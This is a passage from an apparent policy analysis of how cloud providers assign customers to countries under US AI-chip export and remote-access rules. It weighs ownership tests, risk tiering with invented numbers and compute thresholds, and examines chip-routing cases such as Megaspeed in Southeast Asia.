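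Pirelli's nationality changed without anyone selling a share. In 2023 the Italian government used its powers over strategic companies to limit the influence of Sinochem, a Chinese shareholder, and reserved the choice of chief executive for Camfin, an Italian shareholder with a smaller stake. In April 2025 Pirelli's board declared that Sinochem no longer controlled the company, over the objections of the directors Sinochem had nominated. Pirelli had a commercial reason to want this, because American restrictions on Chinese technology in connected cars threatened its sales of tires with sensors. Before the declaration, a cloud provider might have classed Pirelli as Chinese based on Pirelli's own accounts. Afterward, the provider could cite the board's declaration as grounds not to, though Sinochem still held 37 percent of the company.

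All four would simply be foreign customers under the 2024 proposal.

### Missing a Chinese company, or inventing one

A provider can make two kinds of mistake with these tests. It can miss that a Chinese group controls a company, and that company can then rent chips the group could not buy. It can also treat an independent company as Chinese, and an honest customer then has to wait for a license or cannot rent the chips at all.

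Looser tests make the first mistake more likely. A test based on place of incorporation would miss Alibaba, Lazada and PDD, and a 50 percent ownership test would miss Alibaba and PDD. The BIS test, which combines headquarters and ultimate parent, classifies Alibaba and Lazada correctly and is probably the best simple test available, although relocation is its weak point.

A company might move its headquarters to escape the rule, or for sound commercial reasons such as attracting foreign investors or being closer to its customers. The provider can't know the company's motives, but it can find out what moved. The move is real if the chief executive, the senior engineers and control of the company's accounts are now in Singapore, but not if the company has only a lawyer and a meeting room there. Many companies will fall in between, with executives in Singapore and most of their engineers in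 Shanghai. For them, BIS has to decide whether it wants to stop Chinese engineers from using the chips, in which case it should count where the engineers work, or is worried about who directs the company, in which case the executives' location matters more.

Stricter tests increase the opposite mistake of assigning a company to a country it doesn't belong to, especially when the company has Chinese founders. Zoom, the video-call company, has its headquarters in California, and its founder, Eric Yuan, is an American citizen who was born in China. No test in these rules makes Zoom Chinese, because none counts a founder's birthplace. But a provider that faces heavy penalties and can't get reliable ownership records may start using names, languages and old addresses as shortcuts. Judging people by their origins is unfair, and it is also a bad way to find hidden owners, because anyone competent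 setting up a front company would choose a director whose name raised no suspicion.

There is already some evidence of excessive caution. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents American companies doing business in China, told BIS that the Affiliates Rule was causing firms to pause or end a broad range of relationships because ownership information was incomplete or unobtainable. The customers they dropped included buyers of harmless and medical goods. The council wants looser rules and gave no count, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the incentive it describes is real, because if an exporter is liable even for an honest mistake, refusing a small customer is cheaper than investigating it.

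The remote access rule encourages the same reaction because it calls for data centers to investigate ownership that doesn't affect whether a license is required. A license is required only if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expects due diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in those countries. Investors in China own small stakes in many public companies. If BIS means "any" literally, a data center in Oslo must look for a 1 percent Chinese holding in a Dutch bank, even though finding one would not make a license necessary.

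BIS would do better to make the consequence depend on the strength of the link, as the Affiliates Rule does. A Chinese headquarters or majority owner would trigger the license requirement. A large minority stake, shared directors or a recent move out of China would prompt more questions, and a founder's birthplace would be irrelevant. This would not decide every case. Pirelli would face more questions but probably no restriction, which seems about right.

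### What a provider can look up

Whichever test applies, the provider needs evidence, and what it can get depends largely on where the customer's companies are registered.

Britain is one of the easier countries in which to look up a company's owners. Its register of people with significant control is free to search and names anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company. One small gap is that someone with exactly 25 percent is a beneficial owner under the 2024 proposal, but that stake alone doesn't put them in the British register. A company with four equal owners could therefore show none.

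Luxembourg closed its ownership register to the general public after the European Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that unrestricted access violated privacy rights. Banks can still use such registers for their money-laundering checks, but a cloud provider would have to show a legitimate interest. Singapore sells lists of a company's registered shareholders but lets only the authorities see its register of ultimate controllers. The Cayman Islands don't let the public browse their ownership records either. In March 2025 the US Treasury Department exempted American companies from reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act, so a foreign provider may have no register to search when it tries to find out who owns a Delaware company.

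A registered shareholder may hold the shares for someone else. A register can confirm that a company exists, who its directors are and whom it has declared as owners, but a cloud provider can't tell from the register whether that declaration is true. The provider can compare the register with the source of the customer's payments and with the customer's financial statements, which usually name parent companies because lenders and auditors want to know about them. Large groups that raise money publicly are therefore the easiest to assign to a country, and private companies with few shareholders are the hardest.

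BIS acknowledges that limited information will be a problem, particularly with privately held companies, and points exporters to commercial services that already trace ownership for Treasury sanctions. Those services are useful for finding companies that belong to any of a few thousand known owners. A search for any owner in China is much broader, and its results will be less reliable.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* criticizes BIS for not telling exporters how much checking it expects when nothing about a buyer looks suspicious. The firm hopes that a small exporter could apply for a license by submitting the results of an internet search and explaining that it lacks the government's resources. It also asks how BIS would decide on an application if BIS couldn't determine the buyer's ownership either. Failure to determine ownership would be a serious problem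 for the remote access rule, because the applications that most need a decision will often involve customers whose owners are hard to find.

The US-China Business Council proposes a safe harbor for exporters that carry out commercially reasonable checks. They would be safe from penalties and could rely on the results for 365 days, and BIS would publish a list of known affiliates to help. The list is a good idea because the government has intelligence that companies can't buy. The 365 days are riskier, because a customer could pass the check in January and sell itself to a Chinese group in February. The 2024 proposal would partly fix this by making customers tell the provider when they add a beneficial owner. If the safe harbor ended on such a notice and didn't protect providers that ignored obvious warning signs, it would still give honest providers some certainty.

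### Uniform treatment needs ownership data too

Even if governments treated all foreign customers alike, as under the 2024 proposal, a provider would need ownership data to exempt American accounts and to identify foreign owners. If a Delaware company belonged to a Luxembourg fund, for example, the provider would face the same closed register in Luxembourg whether it was looking for a Chinese parent or just for a name to put in its records.

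The uniform rule is stricter in some ways, because the provider must identify individuals, while identifying a company can be enough under the remote access rule. A provider that knows Lazada belongs to Alibaba knows enough to apply the chip rule. Under the 2024 proposal, it would still have to identify the people who own a quarter of Lazada or exercise substantial control over it.

If a provider mistakes a Chinese company for an Irish one, the error matters more under a country list, where it determines whether the customer needs a license. Under uniform treatment, the customer goes through the same checks either way, and investigators can correct the wrong entry in its file later. PDD can move its headquarters to Dublin without changing how a provider would treat it under the 2024 proposal, which distinguishes only between American and foreign customers. To pass as American, a Chinese group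 would have to hide its ownership, not just its address.

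## Whether a customer's country is a good guide to risk

Even when a provider assigns a customer to the right country, how much that indicates about risk depends on the rule. Under the remote access rule's customer control, the provider is looking for Chinese ownership itself. When the concern is hacking, as in the 2021 order, country is at most a clue, because most customers from any country are honest and the provider is trying to find the few who aren't.

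A company can hide its country by hiding its owners. A Chinese group that rents cloud computing through a front company in Singapore appears Singaporean until somebody investigates its ownership. A provider that closely checked only the customers that disclosed a Chinese parent would spend its time on honest customers and miss the front companies.

### An invented example

The argument for concentrating checks on some countries is that this catches more bad actors for the same effort. The following example, which uses only invented numbers, shows when that is true.

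A group of cloud providers has 100,000 foreign accounts, of which 5,000 belong to customers from listed countries. There are 100 bad actors among the 100,000, and 60 of them are from listed countries. A full check takes 10 hours and catches 80 percent of the bad actors it is used on. A light check takes one hour and catches 20 percent.

If the providers give full checks to the listed customers and light checks to everyone else, the work takes:

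(5,000 × 10) + (95,000 × 1) = 145,000 hours

and catches:

(60 × 0.8) + (40 × 0.2) = 56 bad actors

The providers could instead spend the same 145,000 hours on full checks of 5,000 randomly chosen accounts and light checks of the rest. On average, they would fully check five of the bad actors and catch four, and they would catch 19 of the other 95 through light checks.

| Rule | Hours | Bad actors caught |
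|---|---|---|
| Light checks for everyone | 100,000 | 20 |
| Full checks for 5,000 random accounts, light for the rest | 145,000 | 23 |
| Full checks for listed countries, light for the rest | 145,000 | 56 |
| Full checks for everyone | 1,000,000 | 80 |

On these numbers, country tiering is an efficient way to catch bad actors. It catches 36 more than light checks for everyone would, and takes 1,250 extra hours for each one. Extending full checks to all other customers would catch another 24, but would take more than 35,000 extra hours for each.

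The list identifies a riskier group of customers, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular customer is a bad actor. A customer from a listed country is 28.5 times as likely to be a bad actor as one from elsewhere, but the chance is still only 1.2 percent. Of the 5,000 people and companies that get a full check, 4,940 are honest. A customer's country may therefore justify asking more questions, but it would be a poor reason to refuse an account.

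Everything depends on how many bad actors remain in the listed group. The number caught is 20 plus 0.6 for each bad actor from a listed country:

| Bad actors in the listed group | Caught by tiering | Caught by random full checks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 56 | 23 |
| 15 | 29 | 23 |
| 5 | 23 | 23 |
| 0 | 20 | 23 |

The second row shows what happens if 45 of the 60 start to appear as customers from unlisted countries, for instance by setting up a company there. Tiering is still better than random checks, but each extra catch takes 5,000 hours instead of 1,250. The advantage disappears when the listed countries have five of the 100 bad actors, because they also have 5 percent of the accounts, and with fewer than five, random checks would work better.

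A government would find it hard to tell which row it was in, because uneven checks distort the evidence. Suppose bad actors are equally common everywhere, with five in the listed group and 95 outside it. The full checks find four among the listed group's 5,000 accounts, or 0.08 percent. The light checks find 19 among the other 95,000, or 0.02 percent. The listed countries look four times as dangerous only because providers checked their customers more thoroughly, and an official could cite the results as proof that the list works.

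The usual remedy is to give a random sample of unlisted customers a full check and compare the results. But a government would learn more by tracing past attacks and illegal rentals to the accounts behind them and looking for what those accounts had in common. Bad actors are so rare in the original example that 1,000 random checks would probably find none, while 10,000 would find three or four and take 90,000 extra hours.

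### People who learn the rule

Airports have faced the same problem. In the late 1990s, American airlines began using a system called CAPS, which compared passengers with a secret profile and flagged some for a closer search. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argue that a terrorist group could defeat CAPS by sending members on harmless flights to see which of them were flagged. The group would then give the bomb to a member who had repeatedly flown without a closer search.

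They compare two airports that can each search 8 percent of passengers closely. One chooses all 8 percent at random. The other chooses 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a close search catches 75 percent of attackers and the basic search 25 percent. The random airport then catches:

(0.08 × 0.75) + (0.92 × 0.25) = 29 percent

If the group has found a member whom the profile never flags, only the random 2 percent can lead to a close search:

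(0.02 × 0.75) + (0.98 × 0.25) = 26 percent

Since a terrorist group can't make unlimited trial flights, Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated how many it would need. They didn't know the real risk scores, so they tried several distributions, some representing a moderately good profile and others a very good one. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and number of trial flights. After four flights without a search, the chosen attacker was less likely to be caught at the profiling airport than at the random one. After six, the profile was useless. These results changed little when the profile was better.

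The result depends on some generous assumptions: that the group has enough varied members to find one who doesn't fit the profile, that each member's score stays roughly the same, and that trial flights carry no risk because there is nothing to find. The catch rates are also guesses. In the model, a defeated profile lowers the catch rate by only three percentage points, while one that still flagged 60 percent of attackers would raise it from 29 to 56 percent. An airport might reasonably accept that risk if it thought many attackers wouldn't make trial flights.

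A country list is easier to defeat in one respect, because the government publishes it and nobody needs a trial run to learn what is on it. But it can be harder to defeat in another. A terrorist group only has to pick a different member, whereas a company has to appear to belong to a different country, which is hard if the provider investigates its ultimate parent. How hard a country list is to evade therefore depends partly on how well providers check the ownership of customers whose apparent country is not on it.

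Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, reply that a trial run can also put an attacker off. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60 percent chance of being flagged. He would get past the close search 15 percent of the time and past the basic one 80 percent of the time, and he won't attack with less than a 25 percent chance of success. If he attacks without a trial run, he succeeds with probability:

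(0.6 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 41 percent

If an attacker makes a trial run and is flagged, he gives up. He attacks only in the 40 percent of cases where he wasn't flagged, so his overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 percent.

This reply is weaker for cloud services. The terrorist gives up because failure has serious consequences for him and he has no better option. A company that abandons an application when a provider asks about its shareholders loses a few days and can try another provider. Refusals would deter more if providers told each other about them.

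Martonosi and Barnett's other finding carries over better. If few people get random searches, the chance of stopping an attacker is approximately:

basic catch rate + (share of attackers flagged × extra catch rate of the close search)

In the invented cloud example, the light check catches 20 percent of bad actors, the list flags 60 percent of them, and the full check adds 60 percentage points to the catch rate for those flagged. The formula therefore gives a total catch rate of 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.6) = 56 percent. If the list flagged 70 percent, the total would rise to 62 percent. Improving the light check by ten points would raise it to 66 percent, provided the full check improved equally, because the light check applies to everyone. This gain would also remain if bad actors changed countries.

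But improving the light check may take more work for a cloud provider than for an airport, which can buy a better scanner and use it on every passenger. If a better light check took the provider an extra half hour per customer, the 95,000 unlisted accounts would need 47,500 more hours, almost as much as all the full checks on listed customers. The improvement is worthwhile mainly if software can do the extra checking, for example by comparing a new customer's payment card and login address with those of accounts the provider has already closed for abuse.

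### How far to trust a risk estimate

There is a mathematical argument for restraint in profiling even when people don't adapt to it. Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* considers a population with one wrongdoer, in which the authorities know each person's probability *p* of being that wrongdoer. They check people one at a time, choosing each person with some probability *q*. They keep no record of whom they have checked, so they may choose the same person again. The average number of checks needed to find the wrongdoer is the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone.

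Checking people in proportion to their risk, so that someone who is ten times as risky is checked ten times as often, takes as many checks on average as choosing people at random. When *q* equals *p*, each term in the sum is 1, so the average number of checks is N. Proportional checking loses its advantage because it repeatedly checks the same high-risk people, nearly all of whom are innocent.

Press shows that the best policy under these conditions is to check people in proportion to the *square root* of their risk. In the invented cloud example, customers from listed countries are 28.5 times as risky, so providers should check them about 5.3 times as often. If there were only one bad actor, with a 60 percent chance of being from a listed country, and a check always worked, the averages would be:

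| Method | Average checks to find the bad actor |
|---|---|
| At random | 100,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 100,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 62,000 |
| Listed customers first, each customer once | 22,500 |

The last row shows that keeping records helps far more than choosing the right proportions. Press acknowledges this, saying that an all-powerful authority would check each person once, in order of risk. He studies the case without records because airports usually don't keep them.

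Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, thinks Press chose the wrong goal. An attacker with a bomb has to be stopped the first time, so the goal should be to minimize his chance of getting through, not the number of checks it takes to find him eventually. The best policy for that goal is to search passengers in order of risk, starting with the riskiest, until the staff run out of time. In Meng's example, an airport can closely search 220 of 880 passengers. The attacker escapes the search 75 percent of the time if the airport chooses passengers at random, about 34 percent of the time if it uses the square-root rule, and 15 percent of the time if it searches the riskiest passengers first.

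Meng also finds that as the authorities get more chances, the best policy moves toward checking everyone equally, although good information about risk always keeps some value.

A cloud provider has features of both cases. It gets one chance to catch a hacker who needs a server for an afternoon, as in Meng's version. But a company training a large model rents for months, so the provider can check it again and has records of what it found before. Press's argument against strong profiling therefore mostly doesn't apply within one provider. It applies better to the whole industry. A customer refused by one company can go to another that doesn't know about the refusal. That second company may also be spending time rechecking an honest Chinese retailer that five other providers have already cleared.

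Press and Meng both assume that the authorities know everyone's risk and that it stays the same whatever policy they choose. Publishing a country list breaks the second assumption, because it gives the riskiest customers a reason to leave the high-risk group. Meng's advice to put everything into the riskiest group is therefore best when a list is new and gets worse as people react to it.

### What finance has learned

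Banks have scaled their checks by country for decades. The main international body setting standards for these checks is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. In 40 recommendations, it sets out what member governments should require of banks and other firms, including customer verification. Firms are supposed to take a risk-based approach, in which country is one factor alongside the type of customer, the service and the way the customer opens the account.

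FATF also names countries with seriously deficient safeguards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and calls on its members to apply enhanced due diligence or stronger countermeasures to customers from them. According to Egan and Heim, the countries on this list in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A longer "grey list" covers countries that have promised to fix weaknesses. FATF monitors their progress but doesn't call for enhanced due diligence on all customers from these countries.

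All three countries on FATF's high-risk list were also in Country Group D:5, but the lists have different purposes. FATF judges how well a government controls its financial system. China is a FATF member and isn't on the high-risk list. A cloud rule that used the FATF list would direct providers to places where criminals can hide money, which is relevant to hacking, but would miss nearly every company that BIS is worried about.

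It is harder to find out whether firms check risky customers more carefully. To test this for *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, mentioned tax and confidentiality, and asked what identity documents the firm would need. The international rules require that authorities be able to find out who owns a company, so the researchers counted a firm as compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

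They assigned different versions of the email to firms at random. The low-risk consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The "corruption" consultant came from one of eight countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and worked in government procurement. The "terrorism" consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The results below come from the international sample, which included only 63 American firms.

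| Response | Low-risk (1,118 emails) | Corruption (429) | Terrorism (425) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 45% | 54% | 58% |
| Refused | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Asked for certified ID | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| Asked for some ID | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Asked for no ID | 9% | 9% | 5% |

The firms did react to the risk, but mostly by not replying. Those that replied asked for much the same identification from each consultant. 34 percent wanted certified ID from the low-risk consultant, 33 percent from the corruption consultant and 37 percent from the terrorism consultant. This comparison is rougher than the ones in the table, because the email also affected which firms replied, but a risk-based approach should have produced a much larger difference. An obviously dubious procurement consultant from Uzbekistan had to write to about 11 firms to find one that would form an untraceable company, the same number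 as a Norwegian. The terrorism consultant had to write to about 18.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to country, because the risky consultants also had risky jobs. It tested only the firms, so it doesn't measure whether people from Uzbekistan are more likely to launder money.

Firms in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the rules than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In a separate experiment on 1,722 American firms, only ten asked for certified ID, and about 42 percent of those that replied asked for no ID at all. Anyone who ranked countries by reputation would have been wrong about where the checks were weakest.

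Findley, Nielson and Sharman later ran a similar test on banks, described in *Banking bad?* (2024). They set up real shell companies, some with signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion and some harmless, and asked internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. According to PoliSciData, which summarizes political science research, the banks responded to risks linked to country, but the effects were small. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes the research more bluntly, reporting that banks and other financial firms still accept customers who may pose a high risk of financial crime.

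A rule that requires cloud providers to check customers from some countries more thoroughly may therefore change less than its text suggests. If providers in the invented example gave full checks to only a third of listed customers, tiering would catch 32 bad actors instead of 56. Explaining the rules probably wouldn't help, since firms in the shell-company experiment were no more compliant when the email stated what international standards required, even when it mentioned penalties. Actual penalties seem to work better. Egan and Heim note that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

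The largest cloud companies would probably do better than the firms in the experiment, many of which were small businesses selling a cheap product by email. A company that rents out thousands of AI chips already negotiates with its customers and has lawyers to read the regulations. Hackers are more likely to use small hosting companies and resellers, which are more similar to the firms in the experiment.

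### Starting with computing power

Egan and Heim would sort customers mainly by how much computing they do. The amount of computing limits what any customer can do with the chips, while country suggests who might misuse them. A training run that takes 50,000 H100s two months would take a single H100 about 8,000 years, so a customer who rents one won't train a leading model, whatever their country. A government might want to know who was renting 50,000 even if the customer was from a low-risk country such as Canada.

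A 2023 proposal would have set the initial threshold at the total operations needed to train the best models of the time, such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have exceeded it. Providers would set warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off access if they had not completed the identity checks by the time the customer reached it.

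Egan and Heim expect few customers to fall near the threshold, because most use far less computing power than the few leading developers. Customers who want thousands of chips also have to ask in advance, because chips are scarce and sales staff negotiate the contracts. The provider would therefore usually know which customers to investigate before they started using the chips.

The threshold would need frequent changes. Egan and Heim expected the computing used in training to double every six to 12 months. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of the largest models in 2023 would be between one-eighth and one-sixty-fourth of the computing used for the largest models three years later, and would cover many more developers. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead, because they let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A regulator would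 have to decide whether to target the most advanced models or any model above a fixed level of ability.

Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, check these details against government registers, and ask what the computing was for. It would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles set by the government and report any match. Many of the possible warning signs concern country:

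- The company or its owners are based in a country of concern or have significant ties to one.
- Its managers are affiliated with research institutions there.
- Its users log in from there, or it sends large amounts of data there.
- It comes from a country on FATF's high-risk list.

Other warning signs don't depend on the customer's country. A company may have unclear sources of money, be on the Entity List, or want much more computing power than developers normally use for the most advanced models. Providers would also watch for changes after the contract begins, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but appears to be training a new one.

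Egan and Heim thus choose which customers to check by how much computing power they use, and consider country only when assessing those customers. This order has a big advantage when ownership is hidden, because a front company can lie about its owners but can't train a large model without using a lot of computing power. Under a country list, a front company in Singapore gets a light check unless something reveals its owner. Under a computing threshold, it gets a full check because it wants 10,000 chips, and the provider may then find the parent in Shenzhen.

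A threshold would cover developers in friendly countries, as the 2024 proposal's training reports would, and it could also cover American developers. Heim and colleagues suggest extending records and identity checks to American customers who use as much computing power as the most advanced models require. A model trained by an American company can be just as dangerous as one trained abroad, but neither a country list nor the 2024 proposal would cover these customers.

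Judging customers by how much computing they rent misses the hacker with one cheap server, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that smaller models can already assist with cyberattacks or raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Their scheme largely excludes running finished models, whereas the remote access rule's threshold covers running as well as training. The size of an account is also weak evidence of intent. Most companies that rent 10,000 chips are ordinary AI developers, so a provider that knew only an account's size would have no reason to refuse it.

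Customers can also divide their work among several accounts or providers. When the US government required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their deposits to stay below that amount, and Congress made such splitting a crime. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to look for single customers posing as several, and to share information so that they can spot one customer using several providers. They suggest cryptographic methods that let two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. American providers would also need assurance that sharing this information didn't violate antitrust law.

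As with the remote access rule's threshold, splitting works much better for running models or small experiments than for a single large training run, which is Egan and Heim's main concern.

### Using both signals

A provider can consider both a customer's country and how many chips the customer rents. In the invented example, suppose that half of the bad actors rent many chips but only 1 percent of honest customers do, in both listed and unlisted countries. These figures are also invented, and they imply a much lower threshold than Egan and Heim's.

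| Customer | Accounts | Bad actors | Chance that an account is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed country, large | 79 | 30 | 38% |
| Unlisted country, large | 970 | 20 | 2.1% |
| Listed country, small | 4,921 | 30 | 0.6% |
| Unlisted country, small | 94,030 | 20 | 0.02% |

Each signal is weak alone, but together they identify a group in which more than a third of the accounts are bad. A large customer from an unlisted country is more than three times as risky as a small one from a listed country, but under a policy based only on the country list, only the small one would get a full check.

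The combination also holds up better when bad actors adapt. The next table compares full checks on accounts from listed countries, on large accounts, and on accounts that meet either condition. It shows how many bad actors each rule catches if 45 of the 60 in listed countries move to unlisted ones, if half of the bad actors with large accounts split their rentals into small accounts, or if both happen.

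| Full check for | Hours at the start | Nobody adapts | Country changes | Rentals split | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed countries | 145,000 | 56 | 29 | 56 | 29 |
| Large accounts | 109,000 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Either | 154,000 | 68 | 55 | 62 | 42 |

Giving closer checks only to large accounts catches almost as many bad actors as the country list does, and adds a fifth as many hours to the 100,000 that both rules spend on light checks. Extending the country list rule to cover large accounts from unlisted countries takes few more hours, because there are only 970 of them. A bad actor then has to disguise both its country and its size to be sure of a light check.

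These results depend on the assumption that half of the bad actors rent on a large scale. The true share may be much higher among companies that want to train or run advanced models, but it is probably close to zero among hackers, in which case the size of a rental wouldn't help identify them. A provider would have to look for other signs, such as a payment card that doesn't match the customer's name, a link to an account it has already closed, or a new server that starts scanning other people's networks within an hour. Considering country alongside those signs could still help, but only with hackers who hadn't thought to hide it.

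## Renting through countries with lighter checks

Routing means getting computing power through a company or data center in a country with lighter checks. Most public information about it comes from journalists, company filings and governments with a stake in the outcome. Press reports tend to cover legal rentals and smuggled chips together.

### Renting, hiding an owner and smuggling

Before November 2026, a Malaysian data center with, for example, 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips could generally have a large Chinese technology company as its main customer without breaking any American rule, if an independent Malaysian company had bought the chips lawfully. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that, until then, data centers in the region could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

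If the Malaysian company secretly has a Chinese parent, the data center looks the same from outside, but since November 2023 the supplier has needed a license to sell the company the chips. If 2,000 of the chips were shipped to Shanghai without a license, that is diversion regardless of who owns the company.

A contract can establish that a Chinese company rented the chips, but who controls the landlord and whether the chips are still in the building each need separate evidence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes the large data centers that some Chinese companies have built in Southeast Asia as a "legal gray area", and smuggling networks as a separate, illegal trade that may have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

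Part of the gray area was American confusion about the 2023 license requirement after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. BIS ended the confusion by issuing guidance. Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) says the guidance suggests that top chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. According to Aaj News' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, an Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because Commerce had already imposed the requirement on it by letter.

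### Megaspeed

Reporters and officials have raised all three possibilities about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in less than three years, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

Megaspeed is entirely Singaporean on paper. It was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and renamed Megaspeed in March 2023. According to the filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, and the only listed officers of both companies are two Singapore citizens.

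Other evidence suggests that Megaspeed has ties to China. The company split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of the New York Times investigation. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, also traces a web of companies to Chinese state investment, which she calls historical. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, reports that Megaspeed's parent company moved its registered address to the design firm's premises in April.

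It isn't clear who ran Megaspeed. Media reports say that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, ended an eight-month term as managing director in November 2023, but *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) identifies her as the chief executive in June 2025. According to Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026), the company says she left that August, while Singapore says she downplayed her role. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 names a different chief executive, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, and says the executives were mostly based in China. If the letter is accurate, the Supreme Court's "nerve center" definition might well place Megaspeed's headquarters in China, though BIS hasn't adopted that definition.

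Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. World Trade Scanner reports that the company quickly bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions, and that the chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Cotton's letter, the purchases made up nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales for the year.

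Much of the money seems to have come from Alibaba. In December 2026 Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in them, with agreements for Nvidia systems and for computing capacity through 2028 (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). The records also include $3.6 billion of deposits from an Alibaba unit and an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 chips from a supplier linked to Inspur (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, 2026).

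These deals expose a weakness in the ownership tests. A customer that prepays for machines and reserves them for years gets most of the benefits of owning them, but it holds no shares, so a search for the ultimate parent won't find it. Banks would call this a question of who controls the asset, and none of the American definitions of a company's country covers that kind of control.

The American investigation began in 2024, after Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In October 2025 Singapore's police said they were investigating suspected breaches of Singaporean law.

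Cotton's letter says American officials inspecting a Malaysian data center found restricted chips still in boxes, which could mean that someone was about to ship them elsewhere or that the building wasn't finished. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* relays a more serious Bloomberg finding, that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centers. The chips Nvidia didn't see could have been in warehouses, at sites it didn't visit, or in China.

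On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred.

| Question | Best evidence | What is still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Did Chinese companies rent its chips? | Internal records of capacity agreements with Alibaba's unit | How much Alibaba used |
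| Is Megaspeed Chinese? | Singaporean on paper, with Chinese origins and reportedly managers in China | US officials are investigating and have published no finding |
| Did its chips go to China? | Nvidia saw far fewer chips than Megaspeed imported | Megaspeed denies breaking export rules, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips |
| Did anyone commit a crime? | No reported charges against Megaspeed as of November 24 | The American and Singaporean investigations continue |

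Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the police had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A credible count would be the best evidence of whether chips were diverted, but it would not show who controls the company.

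### Cases in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models in data centers there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) describes. Malaysia said it was verifying the reports. The chips never had to leave Malaysia. The users were there too, so a provider that judged customers by their login addresses would have found no link to China.

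In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Indosat, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies, bought the chips. There was no mystery about the company renting them out, so this is a much clearer example of open rental than the Megaspeed case.

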